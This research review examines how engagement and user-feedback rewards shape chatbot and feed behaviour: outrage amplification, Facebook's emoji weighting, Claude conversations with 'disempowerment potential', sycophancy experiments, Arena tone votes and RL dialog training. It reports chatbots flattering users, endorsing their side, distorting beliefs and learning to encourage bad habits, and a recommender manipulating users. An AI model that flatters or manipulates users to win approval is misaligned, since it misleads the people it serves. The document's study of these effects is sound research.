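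Two later experiments tested whether hostile posts hold people's attention. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the US election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week. Each group had its own control group.

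The 2024 paper reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more than moderate ones. The later version in the journal *Science* reported that the platform lost some engagement. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people whose feeds contained less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, although they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the loss of engagement as slight.

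In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which variously promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, demoted insults and outrage, or added reliable news. On average across the five, active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The gain from hostile content looks small enough that a company could give it up without losing much. Such content may well hold attention in some places, though, and Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content raised engagement.

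Clicks, reactions and time spent are imperfect measures of approval. People click on a headline before they read the article, and they may stay on a feed because they are annoyed. They give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up after reading it, so we cannot infer from the evidence on headlines whether they would approve of a sad or angry reply.

### What ranking by engagement adds

A feed full of angry posts may simply reflect whom the user chose to follow. To separate the algorithm's contribution, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both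 sets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
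| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm was angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. GPT-4's ratings of the tweet authors' emotions gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend only on how participants read their opponents' tweets.

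This is good evidence that the algorithm amplified anger beyond what people saw from the accounts they followed. We can't tell from the comparison which of Twitter's signals was responsible, because it covers the algorithm as a whole, including the posts it adds from accounts the user does not follow.

The same participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, rating them 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. In Twitter's internal A/B tests, however, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that, in a later experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 SD. The algorithm therefore did better on Twitter's measure of success while choosing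 political tweets that users said they wanted less.

Asking people what they want is not a complete solution. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by the participants' own answers, the resulting feed was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's. It had less hostility towards the reader's own political side and fewer posts from the other side, but about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. A chatbot trained on users' considered approval might similarly become calmer in tone while still endorsing the user's view of who is to blame.

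### Five points for an angry face

Facebook's reaction buttons show how much can depend on the weight a company gives to one signal. In 2016 the company added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" emoji reactions to the "like" button. Using internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The company reasoned that posts with many emoji reactions tended to keep people on Facebook.

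Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that coverage of the story focused on anger even though all five emojis carried the same weight. A post that moved people to press "love" gained as much as one that enraged them, so the formula favoured strong reactions, pleasant or unpleasant, over mild ones.

The angry face was also ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, encouraged people to use it on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Users who did so unknowingly helped spread those posts. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research had found by 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news.

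In 2019, Facebook dropped a proposal to reduce the weight of the emojis, but it later cut the weight to one and a half likes. It eventually reduced the weight of the angry face to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short blog post about the documents, says that this had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook had promoted posts that made people angry for years and gained little from it, much as the recommender simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans learned to manipulate users for almost no extra reward. But these are second-hand accounts of internal research, and they include no measurements of how users felt.

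### Likes as a training signal for people

Feeds also influence what people write, because users learn which posts get likes. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then tested whether the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed the next day.

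Brady and colleagues found that likes and shares had a small effect on how much outrage users later expressed. If a user's tweets usually got five likes or shares and an outraged one got ten, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day. The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Feedback had a weaker effect on negative tweets in general, and no detectable effect on them among the less politically engaged users.

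Data of this kind can't rule out other causes, such as a news story that runs for two days, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 people. Participants chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet 30 times, trying to get as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more and more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those instead.

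Unsurprisingly, people who are trying to get likes learn how to get them, but the experiments also showed that the audience determined the direction of that learning. The researchers stress that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself, so some of these users may have expressed anger they did not feel.

This part of the research on feeds most resembles training a chatbot, since in both cases a writer adjusts its style to whatever wins approval. The learning signal may be cleaner for the chatbot. A Twitter user's convictions, friends and reputation limit how far likes can change what she writes, while a chatbot is limited only by the other rewards its developer chose to include and any penalty for drifting from the original model.

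### What readers feel, and for how long

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find algorithms that keep users coming back, and that people would come back to something that made them feel good. Of their five main predictions, only this one failed. Readers reported more of all four emotions, with happiness rising by 0.12 SD. Choosing algorithms for retention evidently doesn't guarantee that they will favour pleasant emotions.

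The ratings may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because participants had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. They also recorded their own feelings right after judging the author's, which may have made the emotion more noticeable.

Piccardi and colleagues came closer to everyday use by placing short surveys in people's own feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less of the hostile content rated their anger about 5 points lower than their controls did and their sadness about 4 points lower. People who saw more of it rated both emotions higher than their controls did, by about the same amounts. Feelings of calm and excitement did not change.

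The effects were symmetrical even though the first group saw 91% less hostile content than its controls and the second only 23% more, probably because of where the surveys were placed. In both experiments, the survey appeared just after the position where one group saw a hostile post and the other did not. The 5 points are therefore best read as the effect of having just seen such a post. When participants reported after the experiment how often they had felt various emotions on social media that week, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences. Feelings towards the opposing party did differ, by just over 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale in each direction. A change in how people judge others may therefore last at least a day longer than the emotion that came with it.

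The Facebook experiment covered a week but measured only the words people posted. Users who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. People may adapt their tone to the posts around them without feeling any different.

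People remember the experiment largely for the ethical concerns it raised. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) studied the same question without changing anyone's feed. Rain affects the emotional tone of what people post, and the study found that rain in one city also affected the posts of friends in cities where it was dry. This makes it more credible that emotional expression spreads through text, although this study too measured only what people wrote.

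Longer experiments that asked about well-being directly have found no effect on it. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change users' life satisfaction. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings, combined, had no effect on well-being after up to six months. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, although the new rankings made them a little less hostile to the other party.

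These results count against the idea that ordinary feeds steadily push the average user's mood up or down, but they don't exclude smaller or more specific effects. Life satisfaction is too broad a measure to show reliably whether someone spent an evening angry, and the extension used by Stray and colleagues didn't affect people's phones. An average could also hide a minority of users who got much worse, as in the threshold models.

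Opinions changed even where well-being did not. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people to the algorithmic feed, those people moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts it had shown them. A study that measured only mood would have missed this influence. Similarly, a chatbot user might feel no worse after a month of conversations but have come to believe that her family despises her.

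### What carries over to chatbots

A feed ranker works like best-of-N sampling with a very large N, except that people write the drafts. Suppose that 1% of candidates amplify anger and always score highest. A feed that picks the top ten of 1,000 posts would then show only posts that amplify anger, while a chatbot that picks the best of four drafts would amplify anger in about 4% of its replies (1 − 0.99⁴). A single round of selection therefore affects a feed much more than a chatbot.

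A chatbot can catch up with a feed because it can learn to write more of the kind of reply that gets selected, whereas a feed only ranks what others write. If a developer trained each new version on the selected replies, and the new version reproduced them perfectly, the share of amplifying drafts would rise from 1% to 4% after one round, 15% after two and 47% after three. Real reward models are much less consistent, but the example shows why a weak preference that has little effect on one version of a chatbot could matter after several. Posts on Twitter change as users learn what gets likes, a process Brady and colleagues observed, while a chatbot's developer can retrain the model that writes every reply in a few weeks. This control also makes the problem easier to fix, since the developer does not have to change the habits of millions of people.

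The findings about anger probably apply least well to chatbots. Much of the reward for outrage on social media comes from an audience. People share an angry post to show loyalty to their side, and its targets reply, which creates more engagement. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience, so in this respect it is more like clicking on a headline than sharing one. In the Upworthy experiments, sadness increased clicks, but anger did not clearly do so. On this evidence, we should worry at least as much about chatbots that dwell on a user's sadness as about those that stir up anger.

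In a private chat, there is also no one else to object if the chatbot agrees too readily. When someone complains about her sister in public, a cousin may point out that the sister has just had a baby, but the chatbot has only the user's account. It also replies to the user's own situation, whereas most of the posts in these experiments concerned politicians, strangers and events in the news. A reply about someone's own family could affect their feelings more than a tweet about the other party, but experiments on feeds can't show how much more.

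Facebook's experience with the angry face applies most directly to signals that count any response as a success. Developers can learn from a thumbs-down that a user disliked a reply, but they can't learn this from continued conversation, because a user who writes back to protest counts the same as one who writes back in gratitude.

Feeds provide the least evidence about mirroring itself. In the line *m* = *a* + *b*·*u*, Milli and colleagues measured something like a change in *a* when they found that the algorithm's tweets were angrier on average. They did not measure *b*, which describes whether users who were already angry received angrier tweets than calm users did. A recommender can only guess at a person's mood from what she clicks on, and must then find an existing post that suits it. A chatbot can infer mood from the user's own words and write a reply to fit. It could learn to be gloomy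 with gloomy users and elated with elated ones while its average tone stayed the same, and a comparison of averages like the one on Twitter would not detect the change.

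## Votes and ratings: which emotional replies people score highly

Votes on chatbot replies are better evidence of approval than clicks on headlines, and voters are usually rating an answer to their own message. The votes are fairly good evidence for one part of the worry, that people discussing their own lives score replies that take their side above replies that disagree with them. People also tend to prefer cheerful replies to flat ones. It is much less clear whether upset users prefer replies that sound upset too, because the large studies of votes did not compare the emotion in each reply with the emotion in the message it answered.

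### Thumbs on real conversations

The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?*, covers more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each conversation by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her, her value judgments by declaring her partner "toxic" before she has worked out what she wants, or her actions by writing a break-up message that she sends word for word. The researchers call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows whether harm followed.

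These categories describe what Claude told people, so the results are more about endorsement than emotional tone. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found that Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing sycophantically and rarely by making things up. These beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. The calm birthday reply that accepted the user's fear about her family would be a mild example.

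Severe cases are rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases are much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each category.

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average in all three categories. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so more generous voting on relationship advice than on computer code can't explain it.

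Users voted less favourably once they could see the harm. Some wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and "regretted it instantly". The share of thumbs-up votes was well below average in transcripts with signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's actions or value judgments, but it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

Part of the drop follows from the method. The classifier often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Still, the contrast suggests that votes mainly reflect harms users notice. If a user sends her sister a furious message and it goes badly, she may come back and press thumbs-down. But if the chatbot only convinces her that her sister despises her, she has no reason to vote against it, and training on her votes would reward the replies that convinced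 her.

The study cannot establish that distorting replies caused the extra thumbs-up votes. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The difference could appear even if endorsing the user's view had no effect on votes. Suppose that half of the people who rate a conversation about their relationship want reassurance and give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the other half want information and give one 60% of the time, whatever Claude writes. If Claude endorses the user's view in 40% of the first group's conversations and 10% of the second's, the conversations with endorsement get 76% thumbs-up and the rest get 68%.

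The people who vote may also be unusual. Anthropic notes that users tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both. That limits what we can infer about ordinary users, but developers who train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same skew in their data.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not identify the cause. Better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so users send fewer complaints about them and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If so, a growing share of thumbs ratings will reflect how people react to advice about their lives rather than whether the model's code ran.

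### A reward model that was indifferent

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether one of their reward models gave higher scores to the same behaviour. They generated 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a personal decision. They kept the 360 in which a smaller model, instructed to give such replies, did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled whether each reply supported disempowerment.

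The test used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. As N grew, disempowering replies became more common with an artificial scorer that always picked them and rarer with one that always avoided them. The rate barely changed with the standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

A reward model that neither favours nor penalises replies that endorse the user too readily does not correct the chatbot either, because the share of such replies would be about the same after selection as before. In research on people seeking personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of Claude's conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Those figures come from a different measure, but they suggest that some replies do need correcting.

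The flat average could also hide opposite preferences on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. The labels were noisy too. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave similar replies different labels, or did so for two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". These errors make a modest preference harder to detect.

Users gave distorting conversations more thumbs-up than average, while a reward model with broader aims neither favored nor penalized distortion. This fits the idea that the danger depends on how directly a developer relies on user signals, but the two tests used different conversations, and the 360 prompts were deliberately extreme.

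### People prefer advice that takes their side

An experiment can provide the comparison that votes lack by randomly assigning people to different replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three such experiments with 2,405 people.

In two of the studies, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

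In the 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, both in the first imagined dispute and in the live conversation. In the live conversation, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. Because they were randomly assigned to a chatbot, differences between users can't explain the result, as they might for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude.

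The first experiment also separated endorsement from tone. Half of the replies were warm, informal and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Each style came in an endorsing and a disagreeing version. The preference for endorsement persisted when the researchers accounted for style. A chatbot could therefore earn higher ratings by agreeing in a neutral tone, and training it to sound less emotional would not remove the incentive to agree.

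Endorsement affected people's judgment as well as their ratings. After the live conversation, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point out of seven, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the first experiment, the style of the reply made no significant difference to either outcome. In the second, telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference either. These outcomes reflect how people interpreted a conflict and what they intended to do about it, which may affect their anger later, but they don't measure that anger.

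In the imagined disputes, the endorsing replies were compared with replies that told people they had behaved badly, so the result may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The experiments had no separate condition for replies like the soothing birthday message, which acknowledges the hurt and leaves the sister's motives open. Such a reply might have scored as well as endorsement or better. The 9% gap is also fairly small given how critical the alternative was, so many participants evidently tolerated being told they were wrong.

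A small gap can still have a large effect after training, as the earlier example of a reward advantage of 0.5 showed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that, across 11 existing models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When the online community had judged the person asking to be at fault, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases. These figures don't show whether the models learned this from user signals, paid raters or ordinary human writing.

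### Raters who overlook endorsement

Chi and colleagues compared replies that were all broadly supportive, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies with the rubric described earlier, and 8,930 replies received scores from both.

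Emotional amplification, as the rubric defines it, appeared in 18.6% of the replies. That figure includes replies that only matched the user's emotion, so the share that intensified it may be considerably smaller. Soothing was far more common. Recognising the user's feelings, trying to calm them and affirming the user's worth each appeared in at least 80% of GPT-5.6's replies.

The two personas changed endorsement instead. The table shows how many standard deviations each persona moved the replies from the default, and the average ratings from ordinary readers on a scale from 0 to 4.

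| | Default | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | 0 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | 0 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Helpfulness rating | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Desirability rating | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.67 |

Both the friend and therapist personas made GPT-5.6 more soothing. The friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and the user's moral verdict on other people 7 points more often. The therapist offered more alternative interpretations. The two did not reliably differ in how much they amplified the user's emotions, so a check for heated language would have missed most of what the friend persona changed.

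Replies to venting also contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. Most of that difference remained after Chi and colleagues adjusted for negative emotion, conflict, topic and length. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. People who vent write in more negative and more all-or-nothing terms, so the chatbot most strongly endorsed the accounts that probably needed the most caution.

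Ninety-four American adults rated the replies. Each read one post and its three replies in random order, without knowing that a chatbot had written the replies, and each reply got about three ratings. The readers found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. The friend scored an estimated 0.10 points higher, and the 90% confidence interval (−0.08 to 0.27) lay within the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance for equivalence.

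The readers also looked for each behaviour in the rubric. Two clinically trained annotators had both marked 30 instances of endorsement, and the readers, by majority vote, found 18 of them (60%). With only 30 instances, the true detection rate for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The readers found 86% of the instances of soothing. They seldom saw endorsement where the annotators agreed there was none, so most of their errors on endorsement were missed instances.

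Trained annotators had trouble identifying endorsement too. Their agreement on it was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. One reader may take "that was unfair of her" as sympathy, while another takes it as a judgment that the sister was wrong. If trained annotators disagree about endorsement when they are looking for it, users pressing a thumbs-up button probably won't notice it reliably.

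These readers did not penalise endorsement, but they showed no preference for it either. Training on their ratings would therefore do little to make endorsement more or less common, much as with the reward model that Anthropic tested. Endorsement could still spread if it came with something people do like, such as a friend's manner. A developer who adopted a friend persona because users enjoyed it would also get more endorsement, and the ratings would not show the increase.

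The study was also too small to rule out a modest preference for the friend persona, which had the highest average on both ratings. The data are consistent with an advantage of a quarter of a point in helpfulness. As the Upworthy headlines illustrate, a company with millions of votes could detect and train on a difference too small to confirm with 94 people. The personas also differed in several behaviours. Readers may have liked the friend's endorsement but disliked something else about its replies, with the two effects cancelling out.

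The most important difference from the Stanford experiments may be whose problem the replies addressed. Chi and colleagues asked people to judge replies to a stranger's post, while the Stanford participants judged replies to their own conflict, or to one they had imagined as their own, and did prefer endorsement. This is weak support for Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that a reward model learns more sycophancy from people who judge answers to their own prompts, because the two studies also differed in what the less endorsing replies contained. A direct test would have the people who wrote the posts and a group of strangers rate the same replies.

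If the conjecture is right, users rating a chatbot's replies would favour those that side with them, while paid raters scoring the same replies might be largely indifferent to this. A company that replaced some paid ratings with user feedback could then make its chatbot more sycophantic without changing its instructions to raters.

### Cheerful, flat and hostile replies

The largest public source of votes on tone is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters therefore judge replies to their own prompts, as users do when they give a deployed chatbot a thumbs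 up or down, but they also have a second reply to compare.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, used a language model to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones. The table's first column of figures gives how often each tone won against a neutral one. The second gives the tone's coefficient in a regression that also included the answer's length, formatting, emojis and the models' general quality. A positive coefficient means the tone was associated with winning more votes.

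| Tone of the chatbot | Wins against neutral | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | +0.029 |
| Positive | 59% | +0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 |

Visitors to LMArena preferred enthusiastic and friendly answers to neutral ones, and neutral answers to mildly negative ones. The raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. In the regression, the coefficient for length was 0.238, several times larger than that for any tone, and the coefficient for the number of emojis was close to zero. Still, when LMArena adjusted for tone and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped on the leaderboard, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

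Very negative answers break the pattern, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. On its current site, Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where visitors ask to be insulted and enjoy it. If so, voters are rewarding chatbots for using the tone they asked for. But people who ask for a joke at their own expense are usually in a good mood, so these votes are poor evidence of how distressed users would vote.

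This analysis can't show whether people reward mirroring. LMArena told its classifier to ignore the user's messages, so it recorded the tone of the reply, *m*, but not the tone of the message, *u*. Its negative categories also included dismissive, critical or sarcastic replies. One example of a very negative answer is a blunt explanation that a trick question about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge is nonsense. A gentle, sorrowful reply to a bereaved user would probably have counted as positive, because that category included supportive replies. The table compares warm replies with cold ones, and a good mirroring reply to sadness can be warm.

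Distressed users could strongly prefer replies that match their mood without much affecting such averages. Suppose that 5% of prompts come from distressed users, who choose a matching reply over a cheerful one 70% of the time. On the other 95% of prompts, the cheerful reply wins 62% of the time. Overall, the cheerful reply would still win about 60% of votes (0.95 × 62% + 0.05 × 30%). A developer looking at that figure would conclude that people prefer cheerful replies, and would be wrong about distressed users, for whom tone matters most. A reward model trained on the same votes could learn this exception only if enough of the prompts came from distressed users.

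Data for training reward models also lean towards pleasant emotions. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the replies people chose with those they rejected. The chosen replies expressed slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger. Neutral and joyful tones dominated both groups, so a reward model would have only a weak emotional pattern to learn from. The chosen replies were also longer, by an average of 16 characters in about 950.

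On tone alone, people in these votes favoured replies that were positive whatever the user's mood over replies that matched or amplified it. The Upworthy experiments found the opposite pattern, with negative words increasing clicks and positive words reducing them. People may open a sad story out of curiosity and still want a friendly answer when they ask a question. A chatbot trained on votes could therefore become more cheerful while one trained on continued conversation became gloomier, even with the same users.

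### Tests that give marks for matching

Developers also compare chatbots on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Some benchmarks count emotional matching as a sign of quality, so a company could reward mirroring without collecting any votes for it.

Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, tried to measure how likable a chatbot is. A language model played 50 invented characters, each of whom talked with the chatbot for ten sessions of five turns and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. One quality, "emotional adaptation", covers whether the reply recognises the user's emotional state and matches it with appropriate tone and intensity. Read literally, this definition means that a slope of *b* = 1 would score highest and a reply that calms the user would lose marks, although "appropriate" leaves the judge some discretion. On this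 quality, GPT-5 averaged 3.93, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.88 and the open model Qwen3 averaged 3.05.

A language model gave the scores, so they are not evidence of what people like. Rahman and colleagues reviewed conversations with five of the 50 characters and found that the scores agreed well with human judgment. They also point out that the characters' personalities stay fixed, whereas a real user might change in response to the chatbot. A reply that made a real user more irritable over the following weeks would therefore not score any lower.

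In a later study, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored nine models on five conversational skills. They scored "emotion matching" separately from "emotion regulation", the ability to help someone manage an emotion. They compared the models' replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a higher number means more wins.

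In English, GPT-5 had the lowest rating of the nine models for matching, at 653, but the second highest for regulation, at 1,474. Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well at matching, at 1,040, but came last at regulation, at 567. Across all nine models, the English ratings for the two skills had a correlation of about −0.2. That is too weak to mean much with so few models, but it gives no sign that the skills go together. The contrast did not appear in Chinese, where GPT-5 did poorly at both. A benchmark that scored only matching would have missed GPT-5's strength at regulation in English.

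Separate scores don't fully solve the problem, because a judge can count amplification as some other quality and reward it. In one of the test's scenarios, a woman has cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Lv and colleagues praise the Chinese model Doubao for putting her unspoken hurt into words by replying that he could remember a colleague's occasion "yet somehow forgot your most important day". The reply is perceptive, and she may well have wanted to hear it, but it also sharpens her complaint against a husband who has had no chance to explain. Chi and colleagues' annotators might have marked that as endorsement. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings before giving communication advice, and Lv and colleagues use its reply as an example of weaker empathy.

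Lv and colleagues suggest that RLHF may teach models to imitate the language of empathy without the reasoning behind it. They compared finished models, so their test can't show that RLHF was responsible. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports experiments that varied the training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy made replies more empathetic, but it also weakened the models' recall of facts and their honesty about beliefs. Other ways of making models warmer had mixed effects that varied by task and model. The researchers fine-tuned some models on chats rewritten to be warmer and, as a control, others on the original chats. They found that much of the decline came from the change of training data, not the warmth.

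## Laboratory training experiments with user-feedback rewards

We can see from votes which replies people like, but not what a chatbot would learn from them. Experiments in which researchers train a chatbot on a chosen reward leave little doubt that rewards based on users' reactions can change how it handles emotional conversations. Small chatbots rewarded for making people laugh or sound happy became cheerful and supportive. A later chatbot, rewarded with thumbs-ups from simulated users who wanted approval for bad habits, learned to encourage those habits. The experiments provide much less evidence about mirroring in the strict sense, because the researchers mostly measured agreement or average tone rather than whether the chatbot's tone followed the user's.

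### Rewards for laughter, happiness and long conversations

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They then used this fixed record to train new chatbots. Most of the rewards came from what users typed next. A program that predicts which emojis suit a piece of text scored the user's sentiment, and a count of the string "ha" measured laughter. Other rewards covered the length of the user's answers, the length of the conversation, whether the user's mood improved, whether the chatbot asked questions, and how close its reply was in meaning to the user's message.

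To reward conversation length, the researchers had to share it out among the replies. For reply *n* in a conversation of *N* turns, the reward was

γ^(*N* − *n*) × *N*

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ was 0.5, the discount they used elsewhere in the training, the 19th reply of a 20-turn conversation earned 10 points and the fifth reply earned 0.0006. The same fifth reply would have earned 3 points if the user had given up after turn 6. Most of the credit therefore goes to whatever the chatbot wrote just before the user left, and hardly any to the replies that kept the conversation going. Long conversations do earn more in total, but a chatbot trained this way learns mainly from their endings. We can't infer much from it about how rewarding session length would work in general.

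A follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used about 45,000 exchanges and first checked which signals agreed with users' votes. Visitors could press an up or down arrow beside each reply, and the researchers compared about 30 measures across the up-voted and down-voted replies. Users wrote more positively and laughed more after replies they had up-voted. Those replies were also more positive, less repetitive, and closer to the user's message in wording and meaning. Up-voted replies did not come with longer conversations, so votes and length were different signals even with these primitive chatbots.

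One of the 30 measures, "sentiment coherence", was how similar the chatbot's sentiment was to the user's, so rewarding it comes close to rewarding mirroring directly. Jaques and colleagues gave it no weight in the final reward. They named only two of the measures that compared a reply with the user's message as tracking votes, and those were based on wording and meaning. This is weak evidence against the idea that people vote for mirroring. But most chatbots of the time struggled to stay on topic for more than a few turns, so a reply could match the user's mood and still make no sense.

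The researchers also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. People talked with each of them and rated it on a seven-point scale.

| Reward | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original chatbot) | 3.11 | 3.45 |
| User's positive sentiment | 2.47 | 3.23 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 2.48 |
| Up-votes and down-votes | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 1.93 | 2.52 |

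The margins of error run from about 0.3 to 0.6, so only the larger differences are meaningful. The chatbots rewarded for happiness and laughter seemed more empathetic than those trained on length or votes, but none of these rewards improved on the original chatbot. The researchers suspect that with so little data the chatbots learned to repeat a few safe remarks. Training on votes did not increase votes, because users had pressed the arrows too rarely for the chatbot to learn from them.

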